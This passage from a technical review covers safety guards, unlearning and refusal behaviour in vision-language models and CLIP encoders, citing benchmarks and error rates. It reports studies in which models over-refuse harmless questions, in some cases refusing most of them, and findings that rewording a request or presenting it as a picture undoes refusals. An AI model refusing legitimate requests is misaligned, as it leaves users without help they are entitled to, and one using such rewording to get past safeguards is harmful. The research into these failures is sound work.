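The guards also differ in more than strictness. Llama Guard flagged the most pictures in the first two collections and the fewest in the third, so moving its cut-off up or down would not bring it into line with the others. The guards disagree partly because Stable Diffusion's checker looks for sexual content, whereas LlavaGuard also covers weapons, disasters and animal cruelty. Llama Guard was also given pictures without a conversation, which is not its intended use. Nobody labelled the 1.5 million photographs by hand, so an operator can't tell from the disagreement which guard is right.

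The choice still affects how many photographs people must review. An operator who sent human reviewers every photograph that LlavaGuard flagged would give them about 14,000 to check. Sending every photograph flagged by at least one of the four classifiers would give them 91,466.

### Images that developers may not collect

Developers can't train a classifier on images of child sexual abuse in the usual way, because possessing such images is a crime in many countries and research is not a general excuse. Friedrich and colleagues state that they could not legally train or test on them, and Qu and colleagues' ethics board approved the labelling on the understanding that annotators would see nothing illegal to view or own. Redirection and HySAC face the same limit, because both need unsafe examples for training.

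Online services instead look for copies of known files. Analysts at organisations permitted to handle the material, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, confirm that a picture is illegal and compute its hash, a string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. Services receive the hashes but not the pictures. When someone uploads a file, the service computes its hash and checks whether it matches any it has received.

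A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Perceptual hashes, such as those from Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depend on the coarse pattern of light and dark in the picture, so a resized or recompressed copy gets nearly the same hash as the original.

Hash matching finds copies of pictures that an analyst has already confirmed as abuse. It uses no general concept of abuse, so it misses new photographs and newly generated images. CLIP's embeddings instead place different pictures of similar scenes close together, so they can be used to suggest that a picture resembles another, but not that the two are the same file. A service that relies on hashes for this material still needs another way to find new cases, usually user reports and specialist review.

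### What a guard costs and what it leaves alone

A small classifier adds almost no computation to a search service, because the service already has the CLIP embeddings. If the rules change, the operator can retrain the classifier and run it over the stored embeddings without opening the pictures again.

Larger guard models have to process every picture again for each new policy. The smallest LlavaGuard takes 0.075 seconds per picture on one A100 graphics processor. Friedrich and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter version, which needed about 370 processor-hours for 7.94 million pictures. Commercial models cost more. In 2024, Qu and colleagues paid about $20 for GPT-4V to classify 1,000 pictures, and at that rate all 7.94 million would have cost nearly $160,000.

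An unmodified encoder also makes the guard's mistakes easy to find. If a library of 10,000 pictures has 100 unsafe ones and the guard misses ten, someone browsing at random would rarely see one of the ten. But when someone types an unsafe query, CLIP looks for the closest matches, and once the code has removed the 90 flagged pictures, the ten missed ones are the most likely to come first. An encoder with redirection would tend to rank them lower.

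The guard also protects only while somebody runs it, and the Safe-CLIP team objected to filters outside the weights for this reason. Friedrich and colleagues agree that people can remove run-time defences from open models, and they consider changes made during training more durable.

A guard also does not change what CLIP has learned. Any prejudice in CLIP's associations still affects how it ranks the pictures that the guard passes, and every other product that uses the encoder needs its own guard.

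## Erasing or recognising in models that answer questions about images

A guard outputs a label, and ordinary code decides what to do with it. A model such as LLaVA writes its own replies, so it has to recognise what a picture shows, work out what the user wants and decide whether to help. Take a photograph of a handgun on a kitchen table, next to a bowl of fruit, and three requests:

| Who asks | Request | Useful reply |
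|---|---|---|
| someone in a dispute | how to use this to hurt a neighbour | a refusal |
| a blind user | what is on the table | a handgun and a bowl of fruit |
| a moderator | whether the picture breaks a rule against weapons | yes, with the category |

A model that refuses every question about a gun handles the first person's request properly but fails the blind user and the moderator. A model that can't recognise the gun won't give useful advice about it, but it may tell the blind user there is only fruit on the table. LLaVA can make this kind of mistake when it uses the redirected encoder from Poppi and colleagues. Another model might label the gun correctly for the moderator, as a guard would, but still tell the first person how to use it.

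In the photo library, the moderator and the member of the public typed identical words, so CLIP could not tell them apart. People usually reveal more of their purpose when they ask a model about an image, although they can lie. A developer can therefore try to keep the model's ability to recognise unsafe concepts and train it to decide whether to refuse based on the request.

### Unlearning harmful answers

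In a model like LLaVA, erasure can target the written answers instead of the image encoder's embeddings. *SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this. The goal is for a model to forget harmful answers but still recognise what harmful pictures show.

The benchmark has 2,400 harmful pictures, covering six categories with ten keywords each, and 600 ordinary ones. Its 28,800 question-answer pairs form three sets of equal size:

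- The forget set pairs harmful pictures and questions with the harmful answers that LLaVA-1.5 gave.
- The retain set has harmless questions about the same keywords and the same pictures, with the original model's answers.
- The prompt decouple set puts the questions from the forget set next to harmless pictures.

Chen and colleagues compared four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, making the harmful answers less likely. Gradient difference does the same while training normally on the retain set. KL minimisation also runs training backwards on the forget set, but penalises any change in the model's output probabilities on the retain set. Preference optimisation trains the model to answer harmful questions with prewritten refusals.

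The table shows the results for the smaller of two LLaVA models. The first two columns are for harmful questions that were not in the training data. The third shows GPT-4o's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the answers to retained questions.

| Method | Harmful answers | Refusals | Quality on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 64.5% | 10.4% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
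| Gradient difference | 1.6% | 0.0% | 85.0 |
| KL minimisation | 1.2% | 0.0% | 78.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.1% | 100.0% | 85.4 |

All four methods nearly eliminated harmful answers, but only preference optimisation produced refusals. Models trained with the other three methods replied to harmful questions with meaningless text, and gradient ascent also ruined the model's performance on everything else.

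The main fault appeared when the team asked questions from the forget set about harmless pictures. As an invented example, "How do I make what is in this picture?" is dangerous if the picture shows a bomb but innocent if it shows a loaf of bread. Chen and colleagues report that all four models refused every such innocent question, while the original model refused none. They call this over-forgetting and conclude that the models had learned to react to the wording of the questions rather than forgetting the harmful knowledge.

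The count of refusals on harmless questions probably includes meaningless answers, since three of the models never refused a harmful question and it would be odd if they refused every harmless one. Preference optimisation gives the clearest evidence because the model trained with it did produce refusals.

As a remedy, the team added the prompt decouple set to the training. With gradient difference, for example, the total loss becomes

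$$L=-\alpha L_F+\beta L_R+\gamma L_{PD}$$

where $L_F$, $L_R$ and $L_{PD}$ are the ordinary training losses on the forget, retain and prompt decouple sets. The minus sign makes the model worse at reproducing the harmful answers. The last term teaches it to answer the same questions normally when the picture is harmless.

With this term, refusals of innocent questions fell to between 28% and 30% in the smaller model and between 27% and 32% in the larger one. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of 79.5%, more than any in its results table. A model that refuses more than a quarter of innocent questions would still frustrate many users. The method is also sensitive to the balance between the weights. When the team tripled $\alpha$ and cut the other two weights to a third, the model's answers to retained questions no longer shared any wording with the original's.

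The preference-optimised model can probably still describe a gun to a blind user, because the retained questions include some about harmful pictures. The benchmark does not measure how well a model labels pictures as safe or unsafe, which is the moderator's task.

### Refusals that depend on wording

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) attribute over-refusal to safety fine-tuning, which trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and they recommend unlearning instead. They found that fine-tuned models relied partly on superficial wording, so rewording a question without changing its meaning could undo a refusal or trigger one.

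They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe questions about pictures, and compared this approach with two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU. The table gives the shares on VLGuard's test questions.

| Model | Harmful questions answered | The same, reworded | Harmless questions refused | The same, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
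| Safety fine-tuning | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| NPO unlearning | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| RMU unlearning | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The second column somewhat overstates the effect of rewording, because the team tried three versions of each harmful question and counted a failure if the model answered any of them. With a single version, the fine-tuned model answered 24.7% and the RMU model 5.1%, so unlearning still performed clearly better.

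On SPA-VL, another safety dataset, the fine-tuned model refused 68.7% of harmless questions even without rewording. The original model refused 14.7% and the RMU model 18.1%, but the RMU model gave harmful answers slightly more often than the fine-tuned one (17.7% against 14.3%).

NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a gentler form of gradient ascent. For an unsafe example $x$, it minimises

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

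where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the new and the original model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $\beta=1$, the downward push has weakened to 18% of its initial strength by the time the example is a tenth as likely as it was. Plain gradient ascent keeps pushing, which helps explain why it ruined the model in the SafeEraser tests.

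RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. It minimises

$$\|M_\theta(x)-c\,v\|^2$$

where $M_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations in a middle layer, $v$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its length. Safe-CLIP moves a stabbing towards a plate of pancakes, whereas RMU moves it towards noise.

On VLGuard's harmful questions, the fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time, while the RMU model refused 4.8% and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%. Chen and colleagues count both kinds of reply as safe, and both are about equally useless to someone who wants help hurting a neighbour. But a person who asked in good faith learns from a refusal that the model won't help, and may mistake an irrelevant answer for a real one.

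RMU barely changed accuracy on VizWiz, a set of visual questions from blind people (50.1% before and 50.0% after). This is reassuring for blind users, though probably few of the questions concern weapons.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether unlearning causes over-refusal or cures it, partly because they use "unlearning" differently. SafeEraser counts preference optimisation as unlearning, although it trains on refusals, as safety fine-tuning does. But gradient difference and KL minimisation, which use no refusals, did just as badly with innocent questions in SafeEraser's test, so leaving refusals out of the training data is not enough. SafeEraser's remedy suggests that a model also needs harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones.

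### Naming the hazard before answering

Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, found that some models recognise harmful things in pictures but fail to judge them harmful. They gave eight models two tests. In the first, the model chose from four options what a picture showed, such as a swastika or an assault. In the second, it said whether the picture was suitable for a general setting such as social media. One version of LLaVA scored 0.93 on the first test and 0.37 on the second. Erasing the concepts would damage this model's ability to recognise them without improving its judgement of whether they are harmful.

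The test pictures came from a search with the original CLIP, which retrieved the 50 unsafe pictures in UnsafeBench closest to each of 75 unsafe concepts. Three experts then kept the 1,567 that showed the concept. An encoder that maps "swastika" to something harmless would have been far less useful for this search.

Qu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the model's judgement. The model answers questions about whether safe and unsafe pictures are appropriate, and a classifier scores each answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and penalises drift from the original model. They report better results than with ordinary fine-tuning and little loss of general ability.

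Other researchers train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. For *MSR-Align* (2025), GPT-4o used a safety policy to write step-by-step explanations for pictures and requests in 20 risk categories, and the best explanations became training data. In *HomeGuard* (2026), which concerns household robots, the model must locate the relevant objects and describe their state, such as temperature or position, before it judges the risk. Without this step, models tend to miss hazards in cluttered rooms or report hazards that aren't there.

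*Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (2026) sets a similar condition through a reward, which an answer earns only if it names at least one hazard from a prepared list and explains why it is dangerous. However, the language model that scores the answer is given only the text. If the question already mentions petrol and a lighter, a model could earn the reward without recognising either in the picture.

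Some evidence suggests that pointing out the right object helps models answer correctly. In *RiskCueBench* (2026), a test on videos that show early signs of danger, models were much more accurate when their reasoning mentioned the visible hazard. When their reasoning had little to do with the hazard, accuracy dropped as low as 15.3%, and the models justified their wrong answers with irrelevant details. This is a correlation, and easy videos could produce both good reasoning and correct answers.

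A safe answer is also poor evidence that the model found the hazard. *EviSafe* (2026) separately scored eleven models on the safety of their answers and on how well they located the evidence in the picture or the text. The models' profiles differed between the two scores.

### Signals inside the model

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, looked for signs in the activations of models that answer harmful requests that the models recognise the harm. For each layer of MiniGPT-v2, a model similar to LLaVA, they plotted the activations at the last token (word fragment) of the input in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless inputs were mixed in the early layers, formed separate clusters around layer 15, and mixed again towards the output.

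Wang and colleagues found that the parts of the network most important for refusing were in the early layers. When they disabled five of these parts, harmful answers to requests that the models had previously refused rose by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 67 in MiniGPT-v2. They infer that these models determine whether to refuse before fully processing the input's meaning. Their remedy feeds activations from the middle layers back into the earlier ones. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, then detects the risk before the model writes anything. They report that this method cut successful attacks by 97% on average.

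The clusters are weaker evidence than they seem. The harmful inputs came from safety tests, one of which presents requests as pictures of text, while the harmless ones came from science questions and everyday photographs. The clusters may partly reflect these differences in picture style. Such effects can be large. In *Beyond Behaviour* (2026), a study of robot models, the internal response to a developing hazard shrank to about a third of its size once the analysis controlled for motion and changes in appearance.

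Experiments that alter the activations avoid some of this problem. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) used pairs of inputs in which the danger depends on the picture and the prompt together. They copied activations from one input of a pair into the model's run on the other, and measured how much its safety verdict changed. Copying changed the verdict in earlier layers when done at the positions where the two inputs differed, and in later layers when done at the final token. The information that decides the verdict therefore seems to move from those positions to the end of the prompt. The experiment can locate this information even when the verdict is wrong, so a clear internal signal doesn't mean that the model has judged the picture well.

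Developers can still act on such signals. *SafeRI* (2026) describes a recogniser that monitors a model while it writes and intervenes when the text turns unsafe. In tests where most requests were risky, 3.9% to 8.0% of the recogniser's first interventions were false alarms. That share would probably be higher in a service where most requests are harmless.

Activation studies also suggest why models that refuse a written request may answer the same request when it comes with a picture. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that a picture and a text with the same meaning produce different activations in the language model, so the picture fails to trigger the refusals that the model learned from text. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), correcting the shift in activations while the model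 runs cut LLaVA's unsafe answers from 61.5% to as little as 3.2% without retraining. This result supports the same explanation, and it implies that the language model must have kept much of its ability to refuse.

The same mismatch limits erasure. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) shows that a model that can also generate images may still be able to depict an unsafe concept after safety training on text alone.

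### From words to pointing

Some models can answer with a location, either a point or a box around part of the picture. A robot may then reach for whatever is in the box, so a harmful answer can lead directly to a harmful action. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse in words also refuse to give a location. They wrote 15,401 harmful requests in two versions, one asking for an answer in words and the other for a location, and gave them to five models. The table shows the average share of requests that the models refused.

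| Type of harm | Requests | Refused in words | Refused to point |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct harm | 659 | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| social stereotypes | 14,578 | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| physical danger | 164 | 43.8% | 12.7% |

For example, when asked which people in a street scene use drugs, one model replied in words that the picture contained no evidence of this, but it drew a box when asked to point. All five models refused less often when asked to point than when asked to answer in words, for every type of harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the five, also judged all the answers, but a bias towards its own replies couldn't explain the gap in the other four.

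One of the models, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it points. On the stereotype requests, its reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the time, but the model still pointed in more than 99% of cases. Training a model to explain a hazard first therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act on the explanation.

Instructions to refuse unethical requests helped some models but did not close the gap. The team then fine-tuned two of the models on a small set of refusals, mixed with harmless requests and ordinary pointing tasks. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they also trained versions with only one form of safety data:

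| Safety data | Direct harm, refused to point | Direct harm, refused in words | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9.7% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
| words only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| pointing only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 55.0% |
| both | 96.5% | 92.9% | 24.7% |

Training the model only on refusals in words did not teach it to refuse to point, and even made its pointing slightly less safe. Training it only on refusals to point also made it refuse more often in words. The comparison isn't quite even, because the words-only version learned from only 20 refusals and the pointing-only version from 100, but those 20 were enough to raise refusals in words.

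The last column shows how often the model refused requests in MOSSBench, a test of harmless requests that look suspicious. The increase from 15.3% to 24.7% is a real drawback, though smaller than that of some earlier methods. Shayegani and colleagues quote results for a related Qwen model that refused 21.0% of these requests at first, 64.0% after training on safety reasoning and 95.0% after training on VLGuard. Much of the difference comes from the harmless examples in the training data. Without them, the model refused almost every harmful request to point, but also every harmless request in the stereotype test.

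To see what had changed inside the models, the team measured how far each request's activations $h$ lay along a line from typical harmless text prompts to typical harmful ones:

$$\frac{(h-\mu_0)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|^2}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average activations for the harmless and harmful prompts, so the result is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful average. Before fine-tuning, harmful requests to point were close to the harmless average. After fine-tuning, they had moved towards the harmful average, while harmless requests stayed near 0.

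Shayegani and colleagues trained only the language model and kept the image encoder frozen, so the image embeddings did not change. Both models became far more likely to refuse, and Qwen's accuracy on PointArena, a test of general pointing ability, barely changed (65.5% before and 65.4% after). PointArena doesn't test whether the model would still draw a box round a handgun for a moderator who wants to blur it.

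## What erasing costs in the ability to tell safe from unsafe

Shayegani and colleagues taught models to refuse without changing the image encoder, so whatever it recorded about a handgun stayed available. Redirection changes the encoder. If a handgun beside a vase gets the same embedding as the vase alone, no program can be trained to detect the gun from that embedding.

In the HySAC paper, Poppi and colleagues object to unlearning because the model loses the ability to tell safe from unsafe content. An erased encoder may also get worse at recognising flowers or cars, but that is a separate problem and needs different measurements.

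### How overlap limits a classifier

The ShieldCLIP paper (Poppi et al.) describes the ideal encoder as one that gives an unsafe input the same embedding as its cleaned version. If an encoder achieved this exactly, a classifier tested on pairs like the stabbing and pancake captions would receive the same embedding for both captions. It would have to give them the same label, so it would get one caption wrong in every pair, an error rate of 50%.

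Real training will usually produce partial overlap. Write $P$ for the distribution of safe embeddings and $Q$ for the distribution of unsafe ones, and suppose a classifier flags every embedding that falls in some region $A$. Its false positive rate (FPR) is $P(A)$ and its false negative rate (FNR) is $1-Q(A)$, so

$$\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}=1-\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big)$$

The largest value that $Q(A)-P(A)$ can take over all possible regions is called the total variation distance, or TV. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. No classifier can push the sum of its two error rates below $1-\text{TV}$. If a test has equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, the overall error rate is half that sum, which gives

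$$\text{lowest possible error}=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{TV})$$

As an invented example, divide the embedding space into three regions and count how many inputs fall in each:

| Inputs | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | TV | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 70% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| unsafe, before erasure | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.6 | 20% |
| unsafe, after partial erasure | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.2 | 40% |
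| unsafe, after complete erasure | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0 | 50% |

Before erasure, the best classifier flags region 3. It wrongly flags 10% of safe inputs and misses 30% of unsafe ones, for an average error of 20%. After partial erasure, the best classifier flags regions 2 and 3, wrongly flagging 30% of safe inputs and still missing half of the unsafe ones. More training data or a larger classifier won't help. A guard with its own encoder is unaffected, because it works from the original picture or text.

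The argument describes what would happen if redirection fully succeeded, but there are reasons to expect it doesn't. Safe-CLIP's losses reward high cosine similarity, which is weaker than equality. Two embeddings with a similarity of 0.98 are still about 11 degrees apart, and if unsafe inputs all differ from their safe counterparts in the same direction, a simple classifier could detect that difference.

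Even perfect redirection can leave a statistical clue. If most nude pictures get the embedding of a clothed person on a bed, a classifier could learn to flag people on beds. It would catch many nude pictures, but it would also flag harmless pictures of clothed people on beds.

### Finding unsafe matches after erasure

The HySAC paper has the most relevant measurements, from unsafe-to-unsafe retrieval on ViSU. The table gives R@1 for libraries of only unsafe items and for mixed libraries.

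| Query | Library | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe caption | unsafe images | 73.1% | 58.0% | 81.4% |
| unsafe caption | safe and unsafe images | 68.4% | 47.7% | 81.1% |
| unsafe image | unsafe captions | 72.8% | 56.0% | 82.2% |
| unsafe image | safe and unsafe captions | 67.1% | 32.1% | 80.5% |

Safe-CLIP is clearly worse than the original at the moderator's task. Looking further down the list helps, but even within the first 20 results from the mixed image library, Safe-CLIP misses the right picture for 14.2% of captions, compared with 4.1% for the original.

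General damage to the encoder probably doesn't explain this, because Safe-CLIP's score on harmless ViSU captions rose from 36.8% to 45.9%. But the harmless images are photographs and the unsafe ones are synthetic, so an encoder that had become worse at all synthetic images would show the same pattern.

An encoder that had erased everything unsafe could still score well on this test, so the fall from 73.1% to 58.0% may understate how much Safe-CLIP erased. With perfect redirection, the stabbing caption would get the pancake caption's embedding, and the stabbing picture would get the pancake photo's. Those two embeddings match, so the search would pair the stabbing caption with the stabbing picture even though neither embedding represents a stabbing. Such an encoder should score about as well on unsafe captions as Safe-CLIP does on harmless ones, or roughly 46%. Safe-CLIP's 58.0% is about halfway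 between that and the original CLIP's 73.1%.

Comparing the two libraries helps show whether safe and unsafe items get mixed up. A match that ranks first in the mixed library must also rank first among the unsafe items alone, so dividing the mixed-library score by the unsafe-only score gives the share of correct first results that stay first when safe items are added. For the original CLIP, that share is 94% with caption queries and 92% with image queries. For Safe-CLIP, it is 82% and 57%. If every unsafe item had the same embedding as its safe counterpart, the two would tie and the share would be about half, so Safe-CLIP's result for image queries is fairly close to that. But these figures measure only rankings, and a trained classifier might still find a difference that the ranking misses.

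HySAC has the highest scores in the table, which Poppi and colleagues attribute to putting different content in different regions. The table can't establish this, because one of HySAC's losses trains it to match unsafe captions with unsafe pictures from ViSU, while the original CLIP never trained on ViSU. Training on the dataset can raise scores a lot. When the team fine-tuned CLIP on ViSU with MERU's losses, its score on harmless captions rose by 13 points, from 36.8% to 50.0%, which is more than HySAC's lead of about eight points over CLIP on unsafe captions.

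A fair control would be a CLIP model fine-tuned to match all of ViSU's pairs, safe and unsafe, without any ordering from the origin outwards. The HySAC variant without entailment comes close, but Poppi and colleagues report only its results for finding safe items. The table is therefore good evidence that erasure makes unsafe matches harder to find, but weak evidence that explicit representation makes them easier to find.

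### Why the overlap is probably incomplete

An encoder that could no longer tell unsafe pictures from harmless ones would have trouble keeping the unsafe ones out of search results, so we can check for overlap indirectly by looking at those results.

The searches with real unsafe images are useful here because nothing in the library matches the query. Each library contains 1,000 unsafe pictures and, under the protocol of the earlier papers, 10,000 random harmless ones. If the embeddings of unsafe and harmless pictures overlapped completely, about one search in eleven would return an unsafe picture first. In the ShieldCLIP paper, this happened in at most 0.3% of caption searches with ShieldCLIP. Its image encoder must still place unsafe pictures differently from harmless ones for them to rank lower so consistently.

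The difference may have little to do with safety, because the unsafe and harmless pictures come from different sources and the encoder might be responding to subject matter or photographic style. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. The ShieldCLIP paper reports that with SafeR-CLIP, unsafe pictures from NudeNet's data never came first, while Yousaf and colleagues found that they did in 27.0% of searches. The two papers' figures differ even for the original CLIP (57.1% against 99.6%).

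The reported results for HySAC also conflict. The HySAC paper reports that 42.1% of unsafe ViSU images retrieve their designated safe caption first, while the ShieldCLIP paper reports that 74.9% retrieve a harmful caption first. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both describe the same searches. The ShieldCLIP evaluation may have used different traversal settings. Either way, rankings like these are a poor substitute for training a classifier on the embeddings.

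### The missing classifier test

A direct test would be to embed the same labelled pictures with the original CLIP and with Safe-CLIP, train a small classifier on each set of embeddings, and compare the classifiers' errors on new pictures. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so we don't know how much of CLIP's ability to tell safe from unsafe is left in Safe-CLIP's embeddings.

The HySAC paper compares HySAC with five other classifiers, but none of them uses Safe-CLIP, so the comparison doesn't show whether erasing makes safe and unsafe items harder to tell apart. The paper's plot of distances doesn't show this either. Distance fails to separate safe from unsafe items in both Safe-CLIP and the original CLIP, yet LAION's classifier uses the original CLIP's embeddings successfully.

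The classifier comparison does address a related claim, that HySAC recognises unsafe content better than other models. Poppi and colleagues tested the classifiers on 1,000 images from NudeNet's data and on a mixed set of 237 safe and 205 unsafe images. HySAC flags an image when the distance of the image's embedding from the origin exceeds a cut-off. The table also includes a second cut-off from the paper's supplement.

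| Classifier | Missed, NudeNet images | Wrongly flagged, mixed set | Missed, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HySAC, cut-off 0.52 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 0.2% |
| HySAC, cut-off 0.53 | 10.8% | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| LAION's classifier on CLIP | 2.7% | 0.1% | 11.0% |
| Concept list on CLIP | 13.6% | 2.0% | 22.1% |
| Q16 | 71.5% | 8.3% | 29.4% |

In the paper's main results, HySAC reaches 99.5% accuracy on the NudeNet images and 78.9% on the mixed set, the best result on each. But the supplement shows that the error rates behind these figures come from different cut-offs, 0.52 for the first and 0.53 for the second, and an operator has to pick one. At 0.52, HySAC flags nearly half of the safe images, and at 0.53 it misses more of the NudeNet images than LAION's classifier does. The NudeNet images are also all unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would score 100% on them.

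On the mixed set, the two error rates of LAION's classifier add up to 11.1%, compared with 23.3% for HySAC at its better cut-off. By the formula above, the TV between the original CLIP's embeddings of these safe and unsafe images is therefore at least 0.89, so OpenAI's unmodified encoder already separates them well. The error rates don't match the accuracies reported beside them, so small differences in this table mean little, but nothing in it suggests that an operator needs HySAC's separate regions to recognise unsafe images. The evidence for HySAC is better on text. Maljkovic and colleagues found that its embeddings group safe and unsafe prompts more cleanly than CLIP's, although most of those prompts came from the dataset HySAC was trained on.

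Anyone who runs the missing test should train a new classifier for each encoder. A classifier fitted to the original CLIP may fail on Safe-CLIP because the embeddings have moved, even if the information is still there. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this problem in text models. It tests probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, by keeping each probe's cut-off fixed while fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning on a safety dataset damaged the results more than fine-tuning on general data at all three amounts of training. The safety dataset did not involve redirection, so the size of the effect may not carry over to CLIP. A service that swaps in an erased encoder should still expect to retrain any guard that reads its embeddings.

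The test should also include a CLIP model fine-tuned only on harmless pairs. Otherwise it would be unclear whether a loss came from erasing or from fine-tuning in general.

### General damage from fine-tuning

Yousaf and colleagues included such a control when they measured zero-shot accuracy on 11 datasets. Five were ImageNet and its variants, including sketches and artistic renditions, and the others covered general objects, pets, flowers, cars, human actions and textures. The control model trained on the safe half of ViSU with Safe-CLIP's preservation losses and no redirection.

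| Model | Average accuracy, 11 datasets | Loss in points | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | – | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuned on safe pairs only | 67.3% | 7.0 | 60.5% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 14.1 | 52.3% |
| Safe-CLIP, retrained | 52.2% | 22.1 | 43.6% |

About a third of Safe-CLIP's loss therefore occurs without any erasing. Redirection accounts for roughly 15 further points in Safe-CLIP and seven in SafeR-CLIP. Safe-CLIP also lost 34 points on the flower dataset, which tests whether a model can tell 102 kinds of flower apart and has nothing to do with safety.

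Search scores can be misleading. The safe-only model finds the right photo for 54.5% of harmless ViSU captions, compared with 36.8% for the original CLIP, but its zero-shot accuracy is seven points lower. Training on ViSU's harmless captions seems to make the encoder better at everyday scenes and worse at distinctions the captions rarely mention, such as the species of a flower.

Yousaf and colleagues then added SafeR-CLIP's three changes to Safe-CLIP one at a time. When they stopped using other safe items in the batch as wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. Choosing the nearest safe target raised it to 58.6%, and ordering the pairs from easy to hard raised it to 60.2%. The first change produced the largest gain, which supports their view that Safe-CLIP's contrastive loss pushes related items apart.

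The losses were smaller on SigLIP, another image-text model. Average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 71.3% with Safe-CLIP's method and to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP's. SafeR-CLIP also tested its version of SigLIP in LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA. LLaVA-OneVision's score fell from 81.8 to 78.0 on MMBench, a broad test of visual questions, and from 89.1 to 87.7 on POPE. A large drop in an encoder's zero-shot accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean an equally large drop in a system built on it.

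### Why the zero-shot results disagree

Two other papers found much smaller losses for Safe-CLIP. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the papers' results for each dataset.

| Paper | Datasets | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | HySAC | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeR-CLIP | 11 | 74.3% | 52.2% | 60.2% | – | – |
| HySAC | 5 | 59.7% | 59.8% | – | 62.7% | – |
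| ShieldCLIP | 6 | 80.2% | 73.4% | 77.1% | – | 78.6% |

In the HySAC paper, Safe-CLIP seems to have lost nothing, partly because its results are averaged over five datasets. It lost 3.5 points on average on three of them, but gains on the other two offset this loss. It happened to do better by 7.7 points on KITTI, which contains driving scenes, and by 3.4 on CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The original CLIP gets only about a fifth of the answers right on each of these two.

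Those three also require only fairly coarse distinctions. An encoder can still tell aeroplanes from dogs in CIFAR-10 after it has lost the ability to tell two kinds of flower apart. The ShieldCLIP paper's results mostly fit this explanation. Safe-CLIP lost 13.3 points on Food-101, which covers 101 dishes, and 9.4 points on SUN-397, which covers 397 kinds of place, but only 1.2 points on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is an exception, because it has a hundred classes and Safe-CLIP lost no points on it.

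The models also differed. Yousaf and colleagues' retrained Safe-CLIP redirects unsafe captions more strongly than the model Poppi and colleagues released, and this probably did more damage. Some of the 22-point loss may therefore not apply to the released model.

Results can differ between papers even on the same dataset. On Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, Safe-CLIP lost 1.9 points in the HySAC paper and 10.4 in the ShieldCLIP paper. The original CLIP scored 83.3% in the first and 74.8% in the second, so the tests must have differed, perhaps in the choice of pictures or the wording of the class names. The 22-point figure is best read as a loss that Safe-CLIP's method can cause on demanding datasets, and the ranking of the methods is more dependable than the size of any one loss. Both papers that tested Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP together found that SafeR-CLIP preserved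 more of CLIP's performance.

ShieldCLIP lost only 1.7 points on average, although it redirects unsafe captions more effectively than either. Careful training can evidently avoid much of the general damage. It can't remove the loss from overlap in the same way, because redirection is meant to make unsafe and safe inputs overlap.

### Damage that standard scores miss

Zero-shot accuracy measures classification, so an encoder can score well on it and still worsen the images a generator produces. In the ShieldCLIP paper, Poppi and colleagues cite *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) on this problem.

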